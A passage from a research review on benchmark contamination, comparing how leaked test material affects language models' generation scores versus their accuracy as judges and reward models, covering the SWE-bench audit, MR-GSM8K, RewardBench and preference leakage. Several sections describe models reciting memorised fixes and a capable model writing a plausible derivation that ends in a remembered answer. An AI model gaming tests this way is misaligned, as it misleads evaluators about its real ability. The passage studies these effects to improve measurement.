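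The leak lowered the models' loss on the reference solutions well before it affected their scores. This loss is lower the more probability a model gives to the correct next token. The researchers used the uncontaminated models to estimate the loss that would remain even with unlimited training on clean text. A single copy of the test set brought almost all the models below that level. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from small models, but it suggests that a leak can make a solution much more probable while the model still fails to write it out.

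This resembles the second regime, although a lower loss is not a judgement. A judge would have to turn the higher probability into a verdict, and these models were too small to test that meaningfully. Davidson and colleagues also found that loss predicted judging performance poorly in their own experiment.

Temperature strongly affects recitation because one wrong token can end it. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so it recites correctly as long as the right token is even slightly more probable than any other. At temperature 1, it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If the right token has a 99% chance at every step, the model reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

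At 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly.

In practice the chance of an error changes along the solution, because each correct token makes the next one easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at position t in a solution usually follows a simple curve:

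loss at position t ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that never goes away, A sets the size of the part that does, and α sets how fast that part shrinks. Adding up the losses gives the approximate probability of reproducing a solution of T tokens:

P(T) ≈ exp[−E × (T − 1) − A × (T^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)]

If E is well above zero, the probability falls exponentially with length, and long recitations are practically impossible. If E is close to zero, the effect of length depends on α. For example, with A at 0.1 and α at 0.5, the model reproduces 17% of 100-token solutions and 2% of 400-token ones. With α at 1.5, it reproduces 84% and 83%, so length hardly matters. The researchers call this "deterministic lock-in" and found it at high contamination. They argue that a higher temperature acts roughly like dividing α by the temperature, which can move a model out of lock-in.

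A model that gives a one-word verdict has only one chance to sample the wrong word, so if the right verdict has a probability of 99%, sampling at temperature 1 returns it 99% of the time. An evaluation at high temperature could therefore remove most of contamination's effect on the generation score but leave much of its effect on judging accuracy, which would widen the gap. The contrast between generation and judging is weaker for judges that write out their reasoning first, although that reasoning doesn't have to follow any particular memorised text.

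The grading software can also limit how well a model scores by reciting solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a fault in a widely used evaluation package gave the benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. Before the repair in August 2025, a model that recited every solution perfectly would also have scored about 70%. A judging test in which the model replies "right" or "wrong" does not use that part of the software.

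### How quickly contamination fades

Most of a model's training may come after it has seen a leaked problem. Bordt and colleagues measured how long the effect of seeing a problem lasts, using multiple-choice questions. Answering these is closer to recognising an answer than to writing one, because the model only has to give the correct completion a higher probability than the others. A judge's task is harder in one respect, because the judge usually sees a single candidate answer with no alternatives to compare.

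In one experiment, a 124-million-parameter model was trained on text that included benchmark questions during one early stretch, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. After another 2.5 billion tokens of clean text, the model still did better on the leaked questions than on unseen ones. After 12.5 billion tokens the advantage had disappeared, even for questions that had appeared 144 times in training.

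A larger model also forgot quickly. The researchers took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four benchmarks, showing it each question four times. Its accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 points. Continuing the normal training for 13% of the remaining steps removed 87% of that gain. The effect was no longer detectable on two of the benchmarks and was about 2 points on the other two.

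One mechanism of forgetting is weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. Each step multiplies an early example's direct contribution to the weights by (1 − learning rate × decay rate). In the experiments, models forgot faster than this shrinkage alone would predict. Applying the calculation to larger training runs, the researchers estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They describe this as a heuristic, and they assumed the decay rate for Llama.

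Schaeffer and colleagues found that later training also weakens memory of written solutions. Continued training on fresh web text lowered the loss on the test solutions for clean models and raised it for heavily contaminated ones. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems lowered test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and raised it for those that had seen more. The same fine-tuning usually improved predictions on altered problems. The contaminated models were learning something general about mathematics while forgetting the test solutions, and in these small models the forgetting had the larger effect on test loss.

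The amount and variety of text used in later training may explain why Bordt and colleagues observed complete forgetting while recognition lasted in the invented-facts experiment. When Bordt and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, the trace of the leaked questions levelled off above zero. Davidson and colleagues used only about 1,000 sentences, so if their models trained on these several times, the trace would probably level off in a similar way. Recognition may outlast recall and still disappear after billions of tokens of new text.

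The timing of a leak would then matter. A benchmark page read once, early in pretraining, may have no effect on either score. Problems leaked near the end of training are followed by little text that could dilute their effect. Copies repeated throughout training also have a lasting effect. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect when questions were spaced as evenly as possible through training, which is roughly how copies on many web pages would appear.

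### Does a remembered answer outlast a remembered solution?

These experiments do not settle the question, since none of them tracked an answer and its worked solution separately in the same model. The main reason to expect a model to remember the answer longer is that it is shorter. An answer such as 17 is one or two tokens, while the solution to a MATH problem runs from 15 to almost 2,000, and the model can make an error at any of them. *Hubble* offers some indirect support. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single leaked copy raised accuracy on three question-answering and sentence-completion benchmarks. In the MATH experiment, one copy lowered the loss but did not raise the score on written solutions. However, the models in the two experiments differed greatly in size and training, so length may not explain the different results.

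However, a model that forgets the middle of a leaked worked solution may also be unable to recall the answer. The answer comes after the reasoning, so the model has learned to predict 17 after "60 − 43 =", but not necessarily directly after the question. It is more likely to remember the answer without the reasoning if it also saw the answer alone, for example in a published list of contest answers.

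Exposure to a problem can widen or narrow the gap between judging and generation accuracy, depending on whether the model can use a remembered answer without the full solution when it writes. Suppose a model scores 50% on generation and 75% on judging without exposure. After exposure and further training, it can recite solutions to only 10% of the exposed problems but still recognises the right answer to 50% of them. Its judging accuracy on these problems rises to 87.5%. If it needs the full solution to answer from memory, its generation accuracy rises only to 55% and the gap widens from 25 points to 32.5. If it can produce the remembered answer whenever it recognises it, its generation accuracy rises to 75% and the gap shrinks to 12.5 points.

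The second outcome is possible because most generation tests grade only the final answer. A capable model can write a plausible derivation and finish with the number it remembers, even if the steps don't lead there. Checking the reasoning on both tests would remove some of this benefit from both scores, and would probably lower the generation score more if the model's own derivations are often wrong.

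### Recitation by recent frontier models

The models in the controlled experiments on worked solutions were tiny by current standards, but much larger models can recite benchmark material too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. The reference solution is the original repair by a human programmer. Both the reports and the repairs are public, and model developers widely use such code for training.

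OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 could see the task, the reference fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to change its approach. A judge model rated how much specific information each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away, and people then reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

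All three models reproduced material from some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 received a short piece of one task description and produced the exact fix, including the new condition in the code. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for another task and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and gave details from its description, along with the fix and its line numbers.

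These repairs are only a few lines long, which fits the finding that short texts are easier to recite. The page gives examples but no rate, so we can't tell how many of the 500 tasks each model has memorised. The questioning was also much more persistent than in an ordinary test, where nobody asks the model to recall anything.

There is some evidence that memory also affected the scores. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that the Django project added this parameter in about version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The parameter was described in Django's public release notes, so the model could have learned about it without seeing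 the benchmark. A search of the training data for the benchmark's text would not find that kind of leak.

Faulty tests made such knowledge more useful. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required specific implementation details and rejected other working repairs. One set of tests required a function whose name was not in the task description. A model that remembers the original repair can use that name, which a programmer with only the description would have to guess.

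The audit did not test judging, but the same faults would affect a judging test that used the hidden tests to label candidates. A working repair with the wrong function name would be labelled "wrong". A careful judge would lose a point for accepting it, while a judge that remembered the original repair could gain a point by rejecting it. On these tasks, memory could raise both generation and judging scores while better programming skill raised neither.

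OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no complete recitation of a repair. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Contamination would therefore affect the gap between generation and judging scores less on SWE-Bench Pro, but the broken tasks could still distort both scores.

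## Are judging tests cleaner when the candidates are new?

A model cannot have memorised a candidate that researchers wrote after its training ended, even if the problem has been online for years. Some researchers have therefore turned old benchmarks into judging tests, partly to avoid contamination. But the judge may still have memorised the answer to the problem, which is enough to judge many candidates correctly.

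### The case for new candidates

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, converted GSM8K from a test of solving problems into a test of grading solutions. They suspected contamination because some models with leading scores on GSM8K and MATH had done unexpectedly badly on a newly released Hungarian school exam. In their view, a model can score well on a benchmark that asks for solutions because it has already seen them. They argue that grading someone else's solution takes real understanding, because the model has to work out the correct result, follow reasoning it did not choose, and examine the assumptions behind each step. They also argue that the same conversion could make any existing benchmark more robust to contamination.

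The benchmark contains 2,999 problems with solutions. 1,418 of the problems come straight from GSM8K, and 222 require a solution in code. The other 1,359 are reversed, so the solver gets the original answer and has to find one of the original numbers. A small mathematics model, MetaMath-7B, wrote the solutions at temperature 1, which produced a mixture of correct solutions and subtle mistakes. Human annotators labelled 48% of the solutions correct. A solution counted as correct only if both its final answer and its reasoning were right. The tested model has to label each solution and, if it is incorrect, identify the first wrong step and explain the error. The overall score is a weighted combination of the scores on these three tasks.

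Claude 3 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V2 scored close to GPT-4 on GSM8K but more than 20 points below it on the combined grading score.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions rejected | Balanced accuracy | First wrong step found | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5% | 91.8% | 80.7% | 48.8% | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 60.1% | 87.2% | 73.7% | 26.8% | 29.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1% | 89.8% | 62.5% | 25.2% | 23.5 |

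The differences are smaller on the verdicts alone, at 7 points for DeepSeek-V2 and 18 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Much of the difference comes from finding and explaining the errors.

Zeng and colleagues regard these results as evidence that grading is robust to contamination. One would expect the same pattern whether the two weaker graders had memorised more of GSM8K than GPT-4 had or were simply worse at grading. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it compared finished models and did not vary their training data.

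Another of their experiments supports the claim somewhat better. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on GSM8K's training problems and about 9,000 graded solutions to such problems. The model accepted only 32% of the correct test solutions and rejected 73% of the incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 53%. So extensive training on closely related problems had taught it little about grading. But it had not trained on the test problems, so it had no leaked answers to recall.

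Narrow training may raise a model's generation score while making it worse at grading. WizardMath and MetaMath-70B, two models specialised in mathematics, had combined scores of almost zero. When the prompt asked them to grade a solution, they strongly tended to solve the problem instead.

In *VERINA*, a related study of programming, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) conclude that memorised algorithms do not carry over to formal specifications and proofs. Their 189 tasks use topics from public collections such as LeetCode, so models have probably seen many of the algorithms. The models write a program in Lean, a language whose compiler can check proofs. They also write a specification, which states what inputs the program accepts and what its output must satisfy, and a proof that the program meets it. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model they tested, produced correct code for 72.6% of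 the tasks, correct specifications for 52.3% and valid proofs for 4.9%, with one attempt at each.

The scores alone don't establish this, because proofs could be harder to write. The scores also come from 2025 models, and repeated correction using the compiler's error messages already raised the proof rate to as much as 20.1%. A more persuasive result from the same paper is that giving models the correct code did little to improve their specifications and sometimes made them worse. If having the code in the prompt doesn't help, remembering it probably doesn't either.

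However, none of these tasks involves judging a candidate. A model writing a proof has nothing to compare with a remembered answer, but a judge usually has the candidate's final answer.

### Matching a remembered answer

In the earlier pencil problem, there are 5 boxes of 12 pencils, 43 are handed out and 17 are left. Suppose a judge remembers the answer 17 and only checks whether it appears in the candidate. The table compares this judge's verdicts with the correct labels for four new candidates.

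| Candidate | Label by final answer | Label by reasoning | Verdict of the matching judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 43 = 17" | Right | Right | Right |
| "5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 43 = 27" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "5 + 12 = 17, so 17 pencils remain" | Right | Wrong | Right |
| "Three boxes and 7 more pencils go, so one full box and 5 loose pencils remain" | Right | Right | Wrong |

Using new candidates does not make a judging test cleaner if the study labels them by their final answers. A judge that had memorised the answer key would achieve almost perfect accuracy just by comparing the last number in each candidate with the key.

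Candidates like the nonsensical sum are common in practice. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models often reach correct final answers to olympiad problems through flawed reasoning. Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *CHAMP*, found the same when they checked 540 solutions to competition problems by hand. They note that models can do this especially when the answer is a value common in training text. Always guessing the most common answer of the relevant type would have scored 33% on their problems. A judge could similarly be misled into accepting a candidate because its answer looks like a typical contest answer.

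The candidate that counts boxes is correct, but it doesn't contain the number 17. A judge that converts one box and 5 pencils into 17 would accept it, but one that only looks for the number 17 would not. Models are sometimes misled by the form of an answer. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to plant errors in correct solutions, it occasionally changed 8/3 to 2⅔ and described that as an error.

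A matching judge's accuracy therefore depends on the mix of candidates. With equal numbers of all four kinds and labels based on reasoning, the crude matching judge gets half the verdicts right, which is chance level. If it can convert between forms, it gets 75% right. Without the nonsensical sums and the unfamiliar forms, it gets 100% right.

Some backwards problems in MR-GSM8K might allow matching even if no answer had leaked. One problem says that Tom pays $720 a year for car washes at $15 each, and asks how many he gets per month. The answer, 4, is the number that the researchers removed from the original question, so a model that had memorised only the wording of that question could recall the answer.

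Two of the published grading failures suggest that GPT-4-Turbo did not always grade by matching final answers, or did not remember the correct ones. In one, it accepted a solution that calculated 11/8 of $72 as $90 and the profit as $18, when the correct figures are $99 and $27. In the other, it rejected a correct solution because it did not recognise that 112 − 3x = 85 is equivalent to 3x = 112 − 85. Comparing each final answer with the correct one would have given the right verdict both times. The cases were chosen to illustrate reasoning errors, so they don't indicate how often the model relied on memory elsewhere.

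### What judges do when memory and the reference disagree

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that judges use stored answers. Many automated evaluations give the judge a reference answer and ask whether a candidate agrees with it. The researchers replaced the reference with a wrong answer and told the judge to grade against it. A judge that follows the instruction should accept a candidate that repeats the wrong reference and reject one that gives the true answer.

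In one example, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference and candidate answers were both "Bing Russell". The judge marked the candidate incorrect on the grounds that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan.

The experiment covered 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families and four sets of factual questions. Judges' accuracy generally fell most on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type from another question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the swapped ones, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

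The judges that failed did so in different ways. GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the candidates that matched the swapped reference and rejected 85.5% of those that gave the true answer. It behaved as if a candidate had to agree with both the reference and the model's stored knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B behaved more like a judge matching answers from memory, accepting 77% of the candidates that gave the true answer even though the reference contradicted them.

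To check that stored knowledge caused the drop in accuracy, the researchers took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the official one and used the judge's answer as the reference. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, the drop almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a non-standard reference when it matched their own answer. Drops were also small for facts that change quickly, which are likely to be less firmly stored in the models.

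Random swaps may have part of their effect because some of them are absurd. A judge might reject Bing Russell as an odd name for a jungle animal without remembering that the correct answer is Shere Khan. When the wrong reference was a plausible alternative, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%.

Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced the drop on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. The researchers read 50 responses in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all 50 the judge had overridden the reference with its own knowledge. Models trained to reason did better. The ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while the reasoning version lost 13.8.

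This experiment shows that judges rely on stored knowledge, but that knowledge need not come from leaked test items, because a model could learn the facts in SciQ from any textbook. Using it is also part of the task when a judging test supplies no reference. Still, some judges use a stored answer even when told not to. This suggests that, on a contaminated test, telling judges to ignore the final answer and check the steps may not stop them from matching the final answer to a stored one. GPT-5's good result does not rule out such matching, because it shows only that the model follows a reference when it has one.

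### Rewriting the steps

Rewriting a candidate solution to take an unusual but valid route should make it harder to compare with a remembered one. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tested how such rewriting affects judges. It used linear equations generated with random whole-number coefficients, so its results show how unfamiliar steps affect a judge even when no benchmark has leaked.

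For the equation 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, a familiar solution gets 2x + 7 = −5, then 2x = −12, then x = −6. An unusual one first doubles both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, then 4x = −24 and x = −6. A third kind of solution contains an error but still ends in the right answer, for example by writing 2x = −10 and then x = −6. A fourth kind contains an error that leads to a wrong answer. The judge had to say whether the final answer was correct, whether every step was valid and, if not, where the first invalid step was.

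The table includes only solutions with the right final answer, and shows how well three open models judged their steps.

| Judge | Familiar steps: valid solutions accepted | Familiar steps: flawed solutions rejected | Unusual steps: valid solutions accepted | Unusual steps: flawed solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.3% | 98.3% | 24.4% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.9% | 83.1% | 16.1% | 73.9% |
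| Phi-4-Reasoning | 92.2% | 98.3% | 14.7% | 84.2% |

A judge that only matched answers would accept every solution in the table, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. The three models scored 88% to 98% with familiar steps, so they were clearly not just matching answers. With unusual steps, their scores fell to 45% to 49%. They still rejected most flawed solutions, but they rejected valid ones about as often, so they could no longer tell the two apart.

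The unusual steps even affected verdicts on the final answer. For flawed solutions with the right final answer, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy in judging that answer fell from 96.7% to 67.8%. The model could have checked x = −6 by substituting it into the equation.

These results make it harder to use rewritten candidates as a test for contamination. If judging accuracy falls when researchers rewrite the candidates, the judge may have lost the help of a memorised solution, or it may be bad at following unusual steps. Rewriting candidates for problems the model has not seen would help separate these explanations. If rewriting lowers a judge's accuracy by 10 points on new problems and 18 points on old ones, memory might explain the extra 8. This comparison works only if the two sets of problems are equally hard and the rewriting is equally unusual in both.

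Training can make models less sensitive to unusual steps. After fine-tuning on explanations polished by another model, Phi-4-Reasoning accepted 93.6% of the valid unusual solutions and rejected 99.7% of the flawed ones. The same method made Qwen3-14B worse at rejecting flawed solutions. The researchers ran each version only once, and the training data used the same kinds of transformation as the test. They also warn that results on linear equations may not apply to other kinds of problem.

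### Which formats resist a remembered answer?

Even when the candidates are new, a judge that remembers the correct answer can still score well if the test labels candidates by their final answers. The most direct remedy is to give the judge only candidates with the right final answer, some with sound reasoning and some without. A judge that compares final answers instead of examining the steps would then give every candidate the same verdict, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

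Asking for the first wrong step also makes a remembered answer less useful, because a judge can use the answer to tell that a solution is wrong but not where it went wrong. The MR-GSM8K results allow a rough estimate of how much this helps. Qwen1.5-72B rejected 57.1% of the incorrect solutions and found the first wrong step in 19.1%, about a third of those it rejected. If a remembered answer had let it reject every incorrect solution, and it had still found the first wrong step in a third of them, its rejection rate would have risen by 43 points but its score for finding the wrong step by only 14. For GPT-4-Turbo, which already rejected most of the incorrect solutions, the gains would have been 8 and 4 points.

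Neither format fully protects against a remembered worked solution, which also contains the intermediate results. Rewriting the steps makes that memory less useful, but it can make the test too hard. On the unusual solutions to linear equations, the three untrained judges correctly located the first error, or reported that there was none, only 14% to 24% of the time.

These formats also depend on accurate labels for the reasoning. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes an automatic filter that checks both the final answer and the reasoning, and finds that the two checks together work significantly better than either alone. Manual inspection of 17 solutions on which the filter disagreed with GPT-5.4 showed that the reasoning check had accepted 10 of them even though an important step was missing. If a study used such lenient verdicts as labels, some flawed candidates with the right answer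 would count as correct, and a judge would again gain points by matching answers.

Making only the judging test more resistant to contamination can distort the generation–judging gap more than leaving both tests unprotected. In the earlier worked example, heavy exposure shrinks the gap from 25 points to about 18 if memory helps equally often with both tests. If the judging format makes remembered answers useless, judging accuracy stays at 75% while the generation score still rises to 63.5%, so the measured gap falls to 11.5 points. The generation test would need similar protection, such as grading the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, although a model could still pass by reciting a memorised solution.

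## When is the judging test the more contaminated one?

Many judging benchmarks are public files of fixed candidate responses with labels, and developers train judges on files of the same kind. The clearest case is the reward model, which predicts people's preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is higher for better responses.

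A reward model is usually a copy of a language model trained further on graded responses. Since it outputs scores instead of text, a study of the generation–judging gap has to compare its judging accuracy with another model's generation score, perhaps that of the model it was copied from. Test material in the extra training can then raise only the judging accuracy. In the earlier worked example, 30% of the problems were exposed. If the reward model has memorised the verdicts on 90% of the exposed candidates, its overall judging accuracy rises from 75% to about 82%. The generation score stays at 50%, so the gap widens from 25 points to about 32.

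### Candidates published with their labels

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The reward model gets the item right if it scores the better response higher, so chance accuracy is 50%. The four main sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) contain 2,985 items, many of them adapted from older public tests.

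The reasoning section has 984 coding items, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and 447 mathematics items. Each mathematics item pairs a reference solution with an incorrect one from PRM800K, a set of model-written solutions to MATH problems with human labels on individual steps. The reference solutions have been public for years. A judge might prefer them without checking the mathematics, because they look familiar or because a person wrote them and a model wrote the alternatives. Nobody seems to have measured how often judges do this.

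The wrong candidates may have leaked too, along with their labels, because PRM800K is often used for training. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists six open process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Four of them were trained on PRM800K. RewardBench could test such a judge on a solution that was in its training data with the errors marked, depending on which part of PRM800K the judge's developers used.

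UltraFeedback, a set of prompts with graded responses, is another possible source of contamination. Lambert reports that it overlaps with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so training a reward model on UltraFeedback exposes it to graded answers to some TruthfulQA questions. If a judging test uses new answers to the same questions, the exact candidates and labels haven't leaked, but the judge may still have learned from the grades which claims are false.

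Benchmark designers can only partly prevent this. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces MRMBench, which takes some of its test items from the validation splits of the public preference datasets HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. Developers usually leave validation splits out of training. The benchmark's designers also exclude reward models known to have trained on similar data, which works only if developers disclose what they used. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released at most one month before the base model. The base model is therefore unlikely to have trained on the benchmark files, but those files can still contain older prompts.

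Some studies openly train on part of a judging benchmark. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses the first 130 labelled examples in each RewardBench category for training and the rest for testing. This split keeps the test items out of training, but the judge can still learn how the benchmark's creators choose better and worse responses. Its score is then not comparable with that of a judge that has seen none of the examples.

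### Skywork's overlap with RewardBench

None of these works measured how much leaked verdicts raise judging accuracy. The closest evidence comes from a case where the prompts overlapped but the candidates and labels came from elsewhere. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets. The larger one, based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard. The benchmark's maintainers then told the team that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with the benchmark's test prompts.

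The overlapping prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. Its makers gave Llama 3.1 405B only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model wrote the user's question as well as the responses. The maintainers suspect that Llama had been trained on the RewardBench prompts and reproduced them. If so, test prompts memorized by one model ended up in another model's training data. Some of the overlap may also have a simpler explanation, since RewardBench borrows from tests whose prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

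Liu and colleagues searched their data for runs of more than seven words or word fragments that also appeared in RewardBench prompts. In their data, 5,402 prompts matched 673 prompts in RewardBench. Preference 700K, a larger set that many open reward models train on, had 15,349 prompts that matched 800 in RewardBench. Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra, released the cleaned data as version 0.2, and retrained both models.

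| RewardBench score | Llama 8B, original data | Llama 8B, cleaned data | Gemma 27B, original data | Gemma 27B, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Both averages rose, although removing a leak that inflated scores should have lowered them. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs may have contained preferences that conflict with RewardBench's, but say they would need to examine the pairs more closely to confirm this.

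The overlap was a weak form of leakage. Llama generated the responses in Magpie Ultra, and another reward model, ArmoRM, ranked them. The Skywork models therefore trained on RewardBench prompts, but with different candidates and without RewardBench's labels. Recognizing a prompt can't by itself show a model which candidate is better, because both candidates answer the same prompt. The same overlap could do more harm in a test that shows one candidate at a time, because candidates may be correct more often on familiar problems than on unfamiliar ones.

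The comparison also couldn't have detected a small effect. Cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but 460 of the 673 RewardBench prompts still had a match in the data. If each of the 2,985 items had its own prompt, cleaning removed the overlap for about 7% of them. With a clean score near 93%, a leak could add at most 7 points on those items, or about half a point overall. Most of the changes in the table are larger than that, and they go in both directions.

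Liu and colleagues also retrained the models after removing every pair with a matching prompt, and the scores were virtually identical. This is better evidence, because it covers all 673 prompts, or up to 23% of the items. By the same calculation, a leak could have added up to 1.6 points. But the original and retrained models may have differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues mention using a validation set to decide when to stop the retraining, but they don't mention this for the original models. The prompts might also have been in the base models' training data. If they were in the data for Llama 3.1 405B, they may have been in the data for the 8-billion-parameter version too, and cleaning the preference data would not undo that.

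The Skywork case is therefore decent evidence that shared prompts without matching labels do little to inflate scores on pairwise tests. It doesn't cover leaks of candidate responses together with their verdicts, from which a judge could learn directly which response to choose.

Liu and colleagues raised the 27B model's score to 96.8 by further selecting and adding training pairs. They did not release that version, partly because they could not tell whether the score reflected better judgement or overfitting to RewardBench. A team can overfit to a benchmark without training on any test items if it repeatedly checks the score and adjusts its training data to raise it.

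### What changed in RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a successor, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots and agreed to share. Most of the rest come from an existing safety dataset, and the researchers wrote 102 themselves. They checked the prompts against twenty common evaluations and found no overlap in the final set.

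Each ordinary item has one right candidate and three wrong ones, so chance level is 25%. The candidates came from 20 models or from people, and how they were made depended on the subject:

- For factual questions, models answered normally or under instructions to include subtle errors. GPT-4o, which was also one of the answering models, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to agree on which answers were accurate.
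- For mathematics, several models answered each question five times. The most common answer became the provisional key, and the researchers checked every item by hand.
- For a section called Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, a model altered each question slightly. Answers to the altered questions became the wrong candidates.
- For precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, programs checked which responses complied.

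The remaining sections of RewardBench 2 cover safety and questions with several equally good answers. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues changed the prompts, the tasks and the number of candidates all at once, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the drop each change caused.

Two simple assumptions give rough bounds on the effect of having more candidates. The original Skywork Gemma model scored 93.8% on the first benchmark, which has two candidates per item, and 75.8% on the second, which has four, a drop of 18 points. If it knew the answer to 87.6% of the original items and guessed on the rest, it would score 93.8% with two candidates and 90.7% with four. If it instead had an independent 93.8% chance of ranking the right candidate above each wrong one, it would beat all three wrong ones 82.5%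 of the time. Under these assumptions, the extra candidates alone could account for about 3 to 11 of the 18 points.

The section scores suggest that harder tasks account for much of the rest. The same model scored 93.2% on Focus, although the prompts were new and each item had three wrong candidates. It had scored 91.4% on the hard chat section of the first benchmark, which Focus was designed to improve on. So unseen prompts don't necessarily lower the score, at least when the wrong answers are off topic. But the model scored 40.3% on precise instructions, a new kind of task.

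The mathematics result is harder to interpret. The model scored 70.5% on the new mathematics questions, compared with 96.1% on the first benchmark's mixed mathematics and coding section. The old items contained public reference solutions, which may have been in the model's training data, while the new ones contain only recent model-written answers. Contamination could explain some of the difference, but the new questions may also be harder, and their wrong answers come from strong models.

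The original Skywork model lost slightly less on the new benchmark than the version trained on cleaned data. It should have lost more if the overlapping prompts had inflated its score. Version 0.2 of the Gemma model, which judging by its name used the cleaned data, fell 19 points, from 94.3% to 75.3%.

Malik and colleagues also trained several reward models from the same base model, Tülu 3 8B, with the same learning rate and one pass through the data. The one trained only on Skywork data scored 87.1% on the first benchmark and 65.8% on the second, a drop of 21.3 points. Two trained only on Tülu's preference data dropped 18.8 and 19.8 points. The difference in drops is small, and contamination is only one possible cause, since the two datasets also cover different skills. The Skywork model still scored higher on the second benchmark than either Tülu model, so most of its advantage was not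 specific to the first benchmark's items.

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks correlated less strongly for outside developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves. They read this as possible "metric capture", meaning that developers may have tuned their models to the first benchmark. This fits the overfitting concern that Liu and colleagues had raised.

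### When the judge is related to the model it grades

A judge can also favour certain candidates even when no test material has leaked. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied models, called students, trained on text written by the judge or a related model. The student picks up features of the judge's style, and the judge then rates it too highly. The contaminated training data is the student's rather than the judge's, and it needn't include any test questions, so this is not benchmark contamination in the usual sense.

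Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then compared the trained copies' responses to two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

Their preference leakage score measures how far each judge favours its own student. For student i and another judge j, the excess is:

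excess = (win rate from judge i − average win rate from judges i and j) / average win rate from judges i and j

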